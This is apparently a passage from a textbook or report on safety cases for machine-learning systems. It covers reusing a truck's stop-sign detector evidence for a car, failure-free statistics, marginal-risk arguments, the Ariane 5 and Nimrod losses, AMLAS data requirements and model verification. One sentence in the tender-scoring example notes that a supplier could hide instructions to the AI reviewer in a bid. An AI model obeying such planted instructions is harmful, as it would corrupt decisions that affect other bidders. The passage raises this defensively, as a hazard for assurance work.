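**Braking distance.** At 16 m/s, the car can just stop within its 80-metre detection range. A loaded truck that brakes at 1.5 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 101 metres from the same speed. The truck's engineers therefore had to make their detector work at a greater distance than the car needs at that speed, which helps the car. But the car can also brake harder, so if it stops for a sign that is not there, the driver behind has less time to react.

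Suppose the truck worked in Germany and the car is for Britain. Stop signs are red octagons in both countries, so what the network has learned about them should be useful. But a speed limit sign reading "50" means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph, or about 80 km/h, in Britain. Most signs also stand on the other side of the road.

**Operating domain.** If the truck drove mainly on motorways between depots, it met few stop signs. The car will meet them in towns, among parked vans, shop signs and closely spaced junctions.

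The engineers can now mark the hazards in the truck's log and add new ones:

| Hazard | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The computer stops sending detections | Unchanged | The car has the same computer and the same emergency response |
| The vehicle misses a stop sign | Changed | The camera is lower and more objects hide the signs |
| The vehicle stops for a sign that is not there | Changed | The car brakes harder, and towns have more objects that resemble signs |
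| The vehicle obeys a sign meant for another road | Changed | The camera position differs and junctions are closer together |
| The trailer swings out under heavy braking | Gone | The car has no trailer, provided that its operating domain excludes towing |
| A garage refits the camera at the wrong angle | New | Fleet technicians serviced the truck, but a car owner may go to any garage |

Much of the truck's safety case is still useful. The car's engineers can reuse its list of hazards and its incident reports. The truck's service also gives them some reason to think that this type of network can detect signs from a moving vehicle quickly enough. The truck's test scores and rate of missed signs do not count as evidence for the car, even in conditions that the two vehicles share, because further training changes the weights and the car's detector is no longer the model that the truck's team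 tested. The old results can still point to possible weaknesses. If the truck often missed faded signs, the car's testers should check for the same problem, because the new network may have inherited it.

### How much failure-free use supports a claim

An operator may want to use a clean record as evidence in its own right. How much it proves depends on the number of trials. Suppose that each trial, such as passing a stop sign, fails with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim at 95% confidence, the engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

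(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3/p trials without a failure, the engineers can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. If the rate were p or higher, they would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the car could miss at most one stop sign in 2,000. To support that claim, it would have to pass about 6,000 signs without missing any. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, that is 30,000 miles. A single miss would raise the number of signs needed to about 9,500.

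Road tests can provide this much evidence, but testing for the rarest failures would take far too long. Under the European rail regulation, a failure is "highly improbable" if it happens at most once in a billion operating hours. Showing this from operation without a failure alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand trains running day and night. Engineers therefore have to support such a claim mainly by analysing the design.

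The calculation also depends on counting signs rather than miles. A truck might cover a million miles of motorway without missing a stop sign, but if it met only one sign per 1,000 miles, it passed only 1,000 signs. That record supports only a claim that the miss rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is six times the car's limit. The engineers should also count missed signs rather than crashes. Most junctions are empty when a vehicle runs through them, so a detector could miss many signs before anybody was hurt.

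A change in conditions undermines the calculation even if the system stays the same. Suppose a detector has passed 6,000 signs without a miss, and 1% of them, or 60, were in fog. For fog alone, the record supports only a miss rate below about 3/60, or 5%. If a new operator works on a coast where one sign in five is in fog, the operator cannot rule out from this record that misses in fog could reach 1% of all signs, twenty times the 0.05% limit. If the old route never had fog, the record contains no evidence about how the detector performs in it.

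Repetition causes a similar problem. If a car drives past the same 300 signs twenty times each and its errors depend mainly on the sign, the 6,000 passes amount to only 300 independent trials, which support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%.

### Arguing that a system is no worse than what it replaces

For many tasks, nobody has agreed on an acceptable failure rate, or even on what a correct answer is. In such cases, developers often argue that the new system is no worse than the one it replaces. The difference in risk between the two is called the marginal risk.

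In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and wrote reusable templates for arguments of this kind. They found that comparative claims often omit how well the older system had been assured and how large a difference would be acceptable. Their templates therefore require developers to name the system they are comparing against, set a threshold for acceptable difference, state quality criteria for the evidence and list the changes that would require a new assessment.

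They distinguish measured comparisons of two systems from arguments based on resemblance. A measured comparison might show, at 95% confidence, that a system misclassifies no more cases than people do. An argument from resemblance holds that a system is safe because it is like another safe system. Their example is a diagnostic tool with the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new, so they consider the tool safe by analogy. This conclusion is too generous, because doctors see the model's output through the interface, and a new layout could make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

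For systems with no correct answer to test against, Lee and colleagues offer a marginal-risk pattern, which compares the new system with another one. Developers first show that both systems do the same task, with the same data and in the same context. They then compare how stable the outputs are, how well each system performs safety-relevant tasks, and how well each holds up when people or other AI systems try to make it fail. They combine the results to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any increase in risk is within a margin set beforehand. They also have to justify their choice of comparison system.

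The worked example is a government process for scoring suppliers' tenders. Two human reviewers normally score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the scoring rules but no past decisions. Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic cases and had both human pairs and human-AI pairs assess them. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and the human-AI pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the organisation can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

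The figures do not support that much confidence. If each case counts once, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case, and a rough calculation that treats the results as independent puts the uncertainty at about three points either way. The 5% threshold is also unclear. The pattern applies it to the difference between the two rates, but in the case study the researchers compare it with the 2.8% rate itself. Neither reading fits a claim to be "no worse", because a limit of 5% on the rate would allow two-thirds more inconsistency than in the human process, and a limit of five points on the difference would allow a rate of 8%.

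Lee and colleagues define marginal risk across nine dimensions, including security and fairness, but give figures only for inconsistency. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. An AI reviewer also introduces new hazards. For example, a supplier could hide instructions to the model in its bid. The comparison of averages would not reveal this unless some of the synthetic bids contained such instructions, so the team also needs to compare the two processes hazard by hazard.

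A more basic limit of comparative arguments is that the old system may not be safe enough. The AI Clinician, for example, made fewer unsafe decisions than doctors but still made thousands. Also, if each new version may be slightly worse than the last, the system could be much worse after ten versions. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline avoids this. The same risk applies to successive general-purpose models.

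### Templates that make the similarity explicit

The five argument templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, from the London safety consultancy Adelard, are less specific about comparison but better at revealing doubts. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for a learned component, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time.

Bloomfield and colleagues want engineers to adapt the structure of their templates to each system, rather than fill in blanks and rely on someone else's thinking. The templates therefore come with an explanation of the reasoning and suggestions for evidence.

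One of their building blocks, "substitution", closely fits the reuse of evidence. An engineer replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, and needs a side claim to justify the step. If engineers argue that the car's detector is reliable because the truck's was, the side claim is that the two detectors are equivalent in every way that affects reliability. Bloomfield and colleagues note that people often leave side claims out to keep a diagram short, but that a real safety case has to justify them. Engineers could not justify the side claim about the two detectors, because of the retraining.

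The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as three missed signs in the car's own trials. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the small number of stop signs on the truck's motorway route. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates. A team that relies on a reference system could look for defeaters in its list of differences in the same way.

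### Ariane 5 and an assumption from Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board's chairman, Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traced the loss to guidance software that engineers had taken over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The board reconstructed the failure as follows:

1. The guidance unit ran a function that aligned its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
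2. The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 flew a different early path from Ariane 4 and reached much higher horizontal speeds.
3. The software tried to convert this value into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
4. The unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup, which ran identical software, had already failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier.
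5. The main computer treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply and broke up under the strain.

Engineers had examined this risk during development. They found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but this was wrong for horizontal speed. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against flight-path data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the assumption was hard for outside reviewers to find in the project's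 documents.

The difference in flight path was known, but engineers did not carry out step 4 of the comparison, which is to check each old assumption against each difference. They would also have found that there was no longer a reason to run the alignment function in flight, so they could have switched it off. Ariane 4's successful flights provided no evidence about the conversion at Ariane 5's speeds. A second unit could not help either, because identical software fails on identical inputs.

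The board concluded that engineers could still have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the guidance unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 flight path. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. Lions accepted that the technical reasons were valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

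### The Nimrod's thirty years of flying

The engineers of Ariane 5 reused software from a different rocket, while for the Nimrod the reference system was the aircraft's own past. Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto hot pipes.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to a summary of Haddon-Cave (2009), *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That assumption helps to explain why the safety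 case was little more than paperwork.

The thirty-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed because the aircraft had changed over that time. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by a safety consultancy, reports that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part in the loss of XV230. The aircraft did not have all three flaws until 1989, so the earlier years were no evidence about their combined effect. The record also included incidents that should have served as a warning.

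Even a record with no catastrophic fires would have proved little about such a rare event. Suppose a fleet flies 300,000 hours in thirty years without one. By the 3/p rule, this record supports a claim that the rate is below one fire in 100,000 hours. At 10,000 flying hours a year, the fleet could still lose an aircraft every ten years.

### Safeguards against careless reuse

The Ariane 5 inquiry led to specific changes in design and testing. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* first recommends switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the rocket needs it. The board also wanted complete simulations before every mission, with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of shutting down, and that every item of equipment containing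 software have its own software review. The case for realistic tests is particularly strong because the board found that a test with the right flight path would have revealed the fault.

Haddon-Cave's proposals were mostly about organisations. In *Piper 25*, a speech on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary website, he said that he had made 84 recommendations and that the government had accepted almost all of them. Many were meant to clarify who was responsible and to simplify procedures. He also wanted people to use safety cases to manage risk instead of assuming safety.

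Hawkins turns that advice into a rule for writing the argument. He separates the risk argument, which shows how the design controls each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence. The risk argument can cover only the system itself and the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Under this rule, thirty years of safe flying could not replace a claim about fuel and hot pipes, so a reviewer would look for that claim and see that it was missing. Hawkins also wants independent reviews, and he wants the operator to update the safety case when the system or its use changes. An update in 1979 or 1989 would have given the operator a chance to find the flaws that those modifications introduced.

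The Ariane board thought that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits. This safeguard would help most with reused components, and it is one of the easiest to provide. For the truck's sign detector, the declaration might state that the team tested it with a camera 2.3 to 2.7 metres above the road, a 60-degree lens and German signs, mostly on motorways. An engineer fitting the detector to a car with a camera at 1.3 metres would see at once that the tests did not cover the new use.

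## Data collection and preparation

The stop-sign requirements specify how well the detector must perform, but the detector has to learn what a stop sign looks like from examples. If no example shows a sign half hidden by a branch, the car may drive past one, and engineers cannot find that gap by reading the code. They therefore write data requirements that specify which roads, cameras and weather the images must cover and how accurately people must label them. A reviewer can check the images against these requirements, even though nobody can read the rules inside the trained model.

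Data requirements serve only partly as a specification, because developers can train on data that meet every requirement and still get a poor model. Hawkins and colleagues accept this limit. They ask the team to show that the data make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements, and they use later tests to check whether a particular model meets them.

### From data requirements to the safety argument

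Stage 3 of AMLAS has four activities:

1. Engineers derive data requirements from the model's performance and robustness requirements. In a separate report they justify why data of this kind would be enough, usually with expert review and statistical analysis.
2. The team collects the data, preprocesses them (by adding labels or removing noise, for example) and augments them, which means adding altered or artificial examples where real ones are too rare, costly or dangerous to collect. A log records each decision and the reason for it.
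3. The team checks the data against the requirements and explains any shortfall.
4. Engineers fill in the argument pattern. Its top claim is that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. One sub-claim is that the requirements are the right ones, and the justification report supports it. The other is that the data meet them, and the results of the checks support that.

The two sub-claims need separate evidence because a data set can meet bad requirements perfectly.

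The log matters most where preprocessing could hide a dangerous case. In clinical records, between 30% and 80% of the data may be missing. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease, whose developers estimate missing blood pressures from each patient's age. This method is common and would look reasonable in the log, but it assigns a typical pressure for their age even to a patient whose pressure is dangerously high. A clinician who reads the log can object to this, but without the log nobody could tell the estimates from the measurements.

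### Why there are three data sets

Developers use the internal test data to choose between the models they have trained, and independent testers check the chosen model on the verification data. The same data cannot do both jobs, because the best of several scores tends to overstate how accurate the model is. Suppose a team trains 20 models that are all correct 95% of the time and tests each on 1,000 images. Some will score above 95% by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 96.3% on average, though it is no better than the others. Real models tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually smaller, but only fresh data can remove it.

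In the earlier example, the car's camera recorded 150 frames of one sign in the last 80 metres. If the team divided the frames at random, nearly identical pictures of that sign would end up in all three sets, and the model could pass verification by memorising the sign. Keeping the sets in separate folders would not prevent this. The team should divide the data by sign, or better by town, before anyone trains a model. Hospital data has the same problem when it includes several scans of one patient.

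The people who gather verification data also have a different aim. Hawkins and colleagues want them to look for realistic ways to break the model, such as fog, rain and ice together with an oncoming car in the wrong lane. Paterson and colleagues add that verification data need not be complete or balanced and will tend to contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. But in their own argument pattern, they claim that all three data sets meet the same requirements, including completeness and balance. A team could avoid this contradiction by writing separate requirements for the verification data.

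### The stop-sign data requirements

AMLAS requires engineers to consider four properties of the data:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the environment and equipment in which the model will work.
- Completeness is how fully the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement.
- Accuracy is how closely the measurements and labels match reality.
- Balance is how evenly the samples are spread over the classes, such as types of road sign, or over other features, such as patients' sex.

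Paterson and colleagues write five requirements for the stop-sign detector and describe how a team might meet them:

| Requirement | Property | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | Relevance | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: all signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | Uses images from Germany and removes those with signs that do not apply in the UK |
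| DR3: each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Accuracy | Trains the labellers and checks a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: there are equal numbers of samples for each sign in the Highway Code | Balance | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples represent each viable combination of the six listed conditions | Completeness | Finds too little heavy rain and adds synthetic samples |

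These are illustrations, and a reviewer of a real safety case would have questions about each.

Cameras with the same resolution can produce different images if their lenses differ, as the comparison with the truck showed. DR1 should therefore state the camera's lens and height, and any image processing.

Removing German signs from the German images still leaves the British ones missing. Britain's give-way sign has words on it, for example, while Germany's is a blank triangle. A detector trained on the filtered images might have had no examples of the British version, and mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign is one of the hazards the engineers identified. DR4 would reveal this gap if the team counted British designs, but DR2 does not, because it only limits which signs may appear. Neither requirement covers which side of the road the signs stand on. Developers could mirror the German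 images to move the signs to the left, but this would also reverse the word "STOP".

DR3 requires labellers to estimate the hidden edges of objects, and labelling mistakes affect testing as well as training. If a labeller draws a box around only the visible half of a sign, a detector that correctly boxes the whole sign would have an overlap of 0.5 with the label. This is not above the usual threshold, so the testers would count a correct detection as an error. Random checks can limit the problem. By the 3/p rule, finding no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen boxes supports a claim that fewer than 1% are wrong.

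Labels are harder to check where experts disagree. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated labels.

Merging classes to balance a dataset does little harm when the classes call for the same response, as warnings about deer and wild ponies probably do for a car. Discarding images of speed-limit signs is riskier. Deleting them at random may remove the few taken in thick fog, so the team should start with images taken in the most common conditions. A dataset with equal classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. Equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have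 corrected this.

The team has to show that the simulated rain looks enough like real rain on a real lens. Otherwise the detector may learn to cope with the simulator's drops and streaks and still fail in a storm. Verification images from the same simulator will not expose this weakness, so the team should keep its few real images of heavy rain for verification.

### Counting the combinations

DR5 is the hardest of the five to meet. The six conditions give 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3) for a single type of sign. Hawkins and colleagues use an example with 43 types, which would bring the total to 74,304. At ten images for each combination, the team would need about 743,000 images. Snow is not on the list, and adding it with four settings would raise the number of images to almost three million.

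The word "viable" in DR5 lets the team leave out combinations that cannot occur, but the team has to justify each exclusion. For example, ruling out glare in the dark would reduce the 1,728 combinations to 1,296, but it would be a mistake on most roads because oncoming headlights cause glare at night.

Some of the remaining combinations are so rare that a camera car would hardly ever record them. Suppose 2% of signs are in heavy rain, 1% are in thick fog and 0.5% are severely damaged. If these conditions were independent, one sign in a million would have all three.

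Testers of ordinary software often deal with such numbers by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The six conditions have 183 pairs, such as heavy rain with severe damage. Each image has one value for each condition, so it covers 15 pairs. Rain and fog have four settings each and so form 16 pairs, which require at least 16 images. The team could cover all 183 pairs with 17 well-chosen images, which is about 1% of the number needed for every full combination.

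The 17 images would miss many combinations of more than two values. They can cover at most 340 of the 847 possible combinations of three, or 40%. They might not include a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which Paterson and colleagues single out as difficult, even though they would show each pair of these conditions.

Leaving combinations of poor conditions out of a data set could be dangerous because their effects compound. Suppose fog, darkness and damage each halve the contrast between a sign and its background, and the detector needs a fifth of the normal contrast. The detector works under any two of these conditions, which leave a quarter of the contrast, but fails under all three, which leave an eighth. A data set that covered only pairs would not reveal this failure.

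Covering all pairs is therefore a reasonable minimum for finding gaps, but it is a poor target for a training set because some pairs would appear in only one image. It is better to cover all pairs and then add every combination of the conditions that experts expect to make each other worse. For fog, ambient light and obstruction, this takes only 36 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will never have complete data. They want the team to find the gaps systematically and explain why each is not a problem, which is feasible only if the gaps are few or fall into groups.

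### What the MLEAP project found

Engineers can count combinations only when they can list the conditions and label each sample with them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, partly to look for more general ways to measure the coverage of a data set. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work, and their results appeared in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

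The project used EASA's definitions of completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the real inputs. For example, a complete set of road images would include thick fog, and a representative set would include it about as often as drivers encounter it.

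The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect these two properties, including how many dimensions the data has and how people label it. They reviewed over 80 references and tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

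The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but an attempt on speech data produced nothing helpful. *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports that no tool could separate the effects of even some of the factors. Most of the tools had not been designed to measure completeness or representativeness. Their output remained "fuzzy", and experts had to interpret it. In the collision-avoidance data, one badly defined set of distance categories produced absurd results.

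The researchers recommend combining several methods, some used before training and others afterwards, when the model's failures can reveal gaps in the data. They expect each new kind of task to need its own combination. As a first step, they suggest that regulators ask developers to document whether they have ensured that their data is complete and representative, which method they used and why. AMLAS already includes similar documentation in its justification report and log. Asking for this documentation is a modest demand, but it is more realistic than requiring a score that no tool can reliably calculate.

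EASA's announcement of the results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says they will support the agency's rulemaking. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

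### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 2, published in November 2024, defines a data quality model and measures for characteristics such as accuracy, completeness and currentness, meaning how up to date the data are (ISO, 2024). It is still in its first edition and was adopted as a European standard in 2025. Part 3, published in July 2024, contains requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" (ISO, 2024).

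A standard measure does not always match what a safety engineer needs. The MLEAP researchers quote a formula for balance from a draft of part 2. For a feature such as brightness, the score is the average divided by the largest difference between any image and that average. If the average brightness is 100 and the most extreme image has a brightness of 40, the difference is 60 and the score is 100/60, or about 1.7. If the team then adds a few night images with a brightness of 5, the average hardly moves but the score drops to about 1.05, even though the data now cover the operating domain better. A single image also determines the result, however many others there are.

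The draft's measure of relevance is the number of relevant records divided by the total, but the draft gives no method for deciding which records are relevant.

In December 2024, ISO also published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It defines a separate lifecycle for data sets, with safety requirements and an analysis of how faults in the data could lead to harm, so it is closer to AMLAS than the 5259 series is. For health care, *Training and test data specification* (2023), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, gives guidelines for writing requirements for such data.

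A team could use ISO/IEC 5259 for its data quality measures and AMLAS for the argument that connects them to hazards. The team would still have to choose and defend its own thresholds.

### Equal numbers or true frequencies

Balance and representativeness often conflict. The MLEAP researchers checked recordings of air traffic controllers and found that women had made 49.5% of them, which is almost perfectly balanced. But the researchers' reference figure for the share of women among controllers was 20%, so the data failed the test for representativeness. They present this as a demonstration of the method, not a verdict on the data.

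There is a good case for balancing the training data. If only one training image in a hundred shows thick fog, a model can get every foggy image wrong and still be right 99% of the time. Adding foggy images makes it harder for the model to reach high accuracy without handling fog.

A test set with equal numbers of frames with and without a traffic sign can make a detector look more reliable than it will be in use. Suppose a detector finds a sign in 95% of the frames that contain one and reports a sign in 1% of those that do not. If half the test frames contain a sign, 99% of its detections are real. If on the road only one frame in a hundred contains a sign, only 49% of the same detector's detections are real.

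Engineers can avoid much of the conflict by reporting results for each condition separately and weighting them afterwards. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 5% in fog. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses 2.55%. It would miss about 0.15% on a route where 1% of signs are in fog, and about 1.1% on a coastal route where 20% are. The team can therefore gather as many foggy images as it needs and still estimate the risk on each route.

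The weighting depends on knowing how often each condition occurs, which the MLEAP researchers name as one of the main difficulties. Weather records can show how often fog occurs, but there may be no record of how many stop signs are faded or behind branches. The researchers found no standard method for balancing the two properties and leave the trade-off to experts. The log should at least include the trade-off and the assumed frequencies, so that the operator can check those frequencies once the system is in use.

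### How much data is enough

Nobody has a reliable formula for the amount of training data that a safe model needs. EASA's MLEAP report lists several rules of thumb, which give wildly different answers for the stop-sign detector:

| Rule | Amount for the detector |
|---|---|
| Tens, hundreds or thousands of examples of each class | Perhaps 2,000 images of stop signs |
| 20% more examples than input values | About 7.5 million images, for frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours |
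| Ten examples for each parameter of the model | 70 million images, for a network with seven million parameters |

Statisticians devised rules of this kind for much simpler models. The report itself notes that neural networks often work well on new data even when they have far more parameters than training examples. Mathematical bounds also relate the amount of data to the model's complexity and the error the engineers will accept. In the project's experiments, these bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

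Developers can also extrapolate from experience by training the model on increasing amounts of data, plotting its accuracy and fitting a curve. One formula in the report is y = 100 + b₁x^b₂, where y is the accuracy in per cent, x is the amount of data, and b₁ and b₂ are negative numbers that the developers estimate. If accuracy is 90% with 1,000 images and 95% with 4,000, four times as much data has halved the error, so b₂ is −0.5. Reaching 99% would then take 100,000 images, and reaching an error of one in 2,000, the invented limit for missed signs, would take 40 million.

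Such a forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the last measurement, but accuracy may level off much sooner. It also assumes that new images resemble the old ones. Another million pictures of clean signs in sunshine would do little to improve a detector that fails on faded signs in fog. The team should therefore plot a separate curve for each important condition and collect more data where the error is still falling.

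The amount of verification data is easier to calculate because it depends on the claim, not the model. For the limit of one missed sign in 2,000, testers need the roughly 6,000 independent signs calculated earlier, in the proportions the car will meet. Showing even a 1% limit separately for each of the 1,728 combinations would take 300 signs per combination, or 518,400 in all. A team is unlikely to find that many real signs in the right conditions, so it has to decide which combinations need their own evidence and defend that choice in the safety case.

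## Model design, training and verification

Two teams that train on the same images can end up with different detectors because they choose different networks and settings. Training also involves chance, so a team that trains the same network twice gets two slightly different models. Stage 4 of AMLAS therefore covers how developers choose and justify a model, and stage 5 covers how independent testers verify it.

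### What goes into the development log

The safety argument for stage 4 makes two main claims: that the selected model meets its requirements on the internal test data, and that the developers built it in a suitable way. Test results support the claim about requirements. The claim about the method rests on the model development log, so the log has to contain reasons as well as settings. For the stop-sign detector, it would cover:

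- The type of model and its known weaknesses. Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a family of networks that find and label objects in a single pass over the image, because other developers have used it successfully for driving. For a medical prognosis, a team might prefer decision trees, which clinicians can follow.
- The settings, the software tools and the rule for ending training. A team might stop once the error has hardly changed for ten rounds, so that the network does not start to memorise its training images.
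- Each technique for improving the model and how much it helped. If nobody has combined these techniques before, the team also has to show that they work together.
- The options that the team rejected, and why.
- Any compromise for the sake of cost, speed or reuse, with evidence that the model still meets its safety requirements.

SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency-braking system, shows why rejected options are worth recording. Its second network checks whether an image resembles the training data. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the developers first gave this network the whole camera image. This initially looked promising because whole images revealed nightfall and heavy fog, but the background outweighed the object. The developers then tried three ways of cropping the image, and stretching the object to a standard shape worked best. Without this record, a later team might go back to whole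 images.

### Choosing among models that all pass

Several candidate models may meet every requirement. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting each model's missed signs against its false detections and choosing one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any candidate with fewer errors of one kind has more of the other. This usually leaves several models to choose from.

Each of the four invented candidates in the table misses a sign in fewer than 5% of the frames that contain one and reports a false sign in fewer than 1% of the others. The last two columns assume that one frame in 100 contains a sign.

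| Candidate | Miss rate | False-detection rate | Misses per million frames | False detections per million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 0.1% | 450 | 990 |
| B | 2.0% | 0.4% | 200 | 3,960 |
| C | 1.0% | 0.9% | 100 | 8,910 |
| D | 3.0% | 0.5% | 300 | 4,950 |

The team can discard D, because B has both fewer misses and fewer false detections. Choosing B over A avoids 250 misses but adds 2,970 false detections, or about 12 for each miss avoided. Choosing C over B adds about 50 false detections for each miss avoided. B is therefore the best choice if the engineers consider a missed frame between 12 and 50 times as harmful as a false detection. Below that range A is best, and above it C is.

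Single-frame errors are a crude measure of harm because the car's decision software can ignore an isolated one. It would be better to run each candidate model with that software and compare missed signs with unnecessary stops.

Developers can also shift the balance between missed pedestrians and false detections without retraining, by changing how confident the detector must be before it reports an object. The SMIRK team set this threshold at 0.448, which kept false detections on the development data within the limit of 0.1% of images. The limit on missed pedestrians was much looser, at 7% within 50 metres. The team's hazard analysis helps explain the difference. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. If the car brakes unnecessarily, the driver cannot counteract it. This reasoning depends on having a driver, so the same threshold could be badly wrong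 for a car without one.

### Independent testers and difficult tests

The more harm a model could do, the more independent its testers need to be. A separate team within the company may be enough for a minor function, while a more critical one may call for another organisation. For SMIRK, the engineering company Semcon led development of the model with support from the Swedish research institute RISE, while engineers from another company, Infotiv, led its verification. The test data should be independent too. For a medical model, testers could use scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

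Besides the difficult combinations described earlier, testers use images from the edges of the operating domain. They also investigate isolated failures. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rain, and its predictions are safe at all but three of the points tested. The testers should gather more data around those three points, since the unsafe regions may extend well beyond them.

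As well as good scores, the safety argument for this stage needs evidence that the testers were independent, their data were adequate and the test computer was sufficiently like the one in the car.

### How much fog the detector can handle

In Paterson and colleagues' plot of the fog test described earlier, the detector's mean average precision falls as the simulated fog thickens, and drops below the required 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5. They label the plot as illustrative, so 0.5 is not a measurement of a real detector.

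Engineers have to convert the fog level into a visibility distance before they can judge whether the car will meet more fog than that. Suppose level 0.5 means that the fog removes half the contrast between the sign and its background. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists roughly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of it remains. With visibility V, the share left at distance d is therefore about e^(−3d/V). If half the contrast remains at 80 metres, visibility is about 350 metres.

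Drivers often meet thicker fog than that. At a visibility of 100 metres, only 9% of the contrast would remain at 80 metres, and half would remain only once the car was within 23 metres of the sign. With the one-second delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, a car can stop in 23 metres only from about 28 km/h or less, so a level of 0.5 leaves less margin than it seems to. The manufacturer could exclude such fog from the operating domain, make the car slow down in it or train the detector further.

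The plot also lacks a comparison between the detector and human drivers. The researchers set out to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a highly competent driver, so the testers would need to measure how well drivers find signs in the same fog.

### What formal verification can prove

Testers who try fog levels of 0.2 and 0.3 cannot be certain about 0.25. Formal verification can cover the values in between, because it proves mathematically that a property holds for every value in a range. Paterson and colleagues use the tool DeepCert, which combines a formula for the fog with the network. For each image in the verification set, DeepCert can prove that no amount of fog below a certain level changes the classification.

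Most proofs of this kind concern local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image x if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a set limit ε. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many images to check. Even if each pixel in a 10 by 10 grey image could only rise or fall by exactly ε, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ variants, or more than 10³⁰. A proof covers all of these and every image in between.

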